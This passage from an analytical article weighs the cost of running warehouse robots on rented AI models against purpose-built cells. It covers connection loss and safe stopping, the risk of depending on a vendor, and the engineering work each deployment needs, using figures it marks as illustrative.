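Losing the network connection is the most immediate problem. The Robot Report cites an estimate that Physical Intelligence's model takes about a tenth of a second to predict the next fifty steps. Arms that take fifty commands a second use up those steps in one second, so the robot stops soon after it loses the connection. The European regulation requires that such a failure doesn't create a hazard. The machine must still be able to stop, and it mustn't restart unexpectedly or drop what it is holding. A robot that uses a rented model therefore needs a local control system that can stop it safely without the model.

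A station still loses output when it stops safely. If the service were unavailable for 0.5% of working time, a figure invented for illustration, each station would lose ten hours a year, or 1,500 parcels at 150 an hour. A one-hour outage would stop all forty stations on the same service and leave 6,000 parcels for someone else to pack. Forty purpose-built cells with local controllers would rarely all fail in the same hour.

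A vendor can also go out of business, raise its prices or retire the model. If there is a 5% chance each year that the customer has to move to another vendor, and moving costs $35,000 per station for new fine-tuning and testing, the expected cost over three years is about $5,000 per station, which barely changes the break-even number. This average is a poor guide for a warehouse company with forty stations, because the company would pay either nothing or $1.4 million, and if it had to move, every station would be out of action until its replacement was ready. The estimate also assumes that the customer has kept its recordings and has the right to use them with another vendor.

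The owner of a purpose-built cell may also depend on the original builder for spare parts or a new program, but the cell usually keeps working after its builder has closed. To get similar protection with a shared model, a customer could pay to run its fine-tuned copy on a local computer, or ask for a contract that keeps a tested version available for the life of the station. Either would make the shared model more expensive.

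### The engineers who come with the model

Collecting Generalist's one hour of robot data is only a small part of the work in each deployment. According to Sacra, Generalist first agrees with the customer on the job and the measures of success. It then recreates the job in its own facilities with the customer's parts, adapts the model, and tests it before it goes into production. The company employs robotics engineers, controls specialists and technicians for this. Sacra concludes that Generalist's early contracts look more like engineering projects than software subscriptions. This is an outside analyst's description, not the company's accounts, but it is consistent with TMTPost's finding that robot-model firms still deliver one project at a time.

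In the example, the $20,000 for set-up would pay for five weeks of an engineer's time at a hypothetical $4,000 a week. If the vendor instead had to assign two engineers for three months, set-up would cost $104,000 and the break-even number would rise from 2,003 to 4,560, even though the model would still need only one hour of demonstrations.

A self-service product such as the Pi API moves this work to the customer or a specialist firm. Almond needed only four days, but it had its own engineers and a robot they had designed. A warehouse without robotics staff would have to hire someone, and that cost would still count toward a, whoever paid it. Sacra also mentions that Skild AI has taken a different route, partnering with robot makers such as ABB and Universal Robots. If the model comes with the arm, the robot maker can solve camera, gripper and connection problems once for many customers.

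Engineering time should fall as vendors gain experience. If each doubling of deployments cut it by 15%, a vendor that needed 26 engineer-weeks for its first deployment would need about five for its 1,024th, since 0.85^10 is roughly 0.2. Companies that build cells also get faster with practice, so the break-even number depends on which side improves faster. Vendors could provide useful evidence by publishing how many engineer-days their tenth, hundredth and thousandth deployments took, including time worked by the customer's staff.
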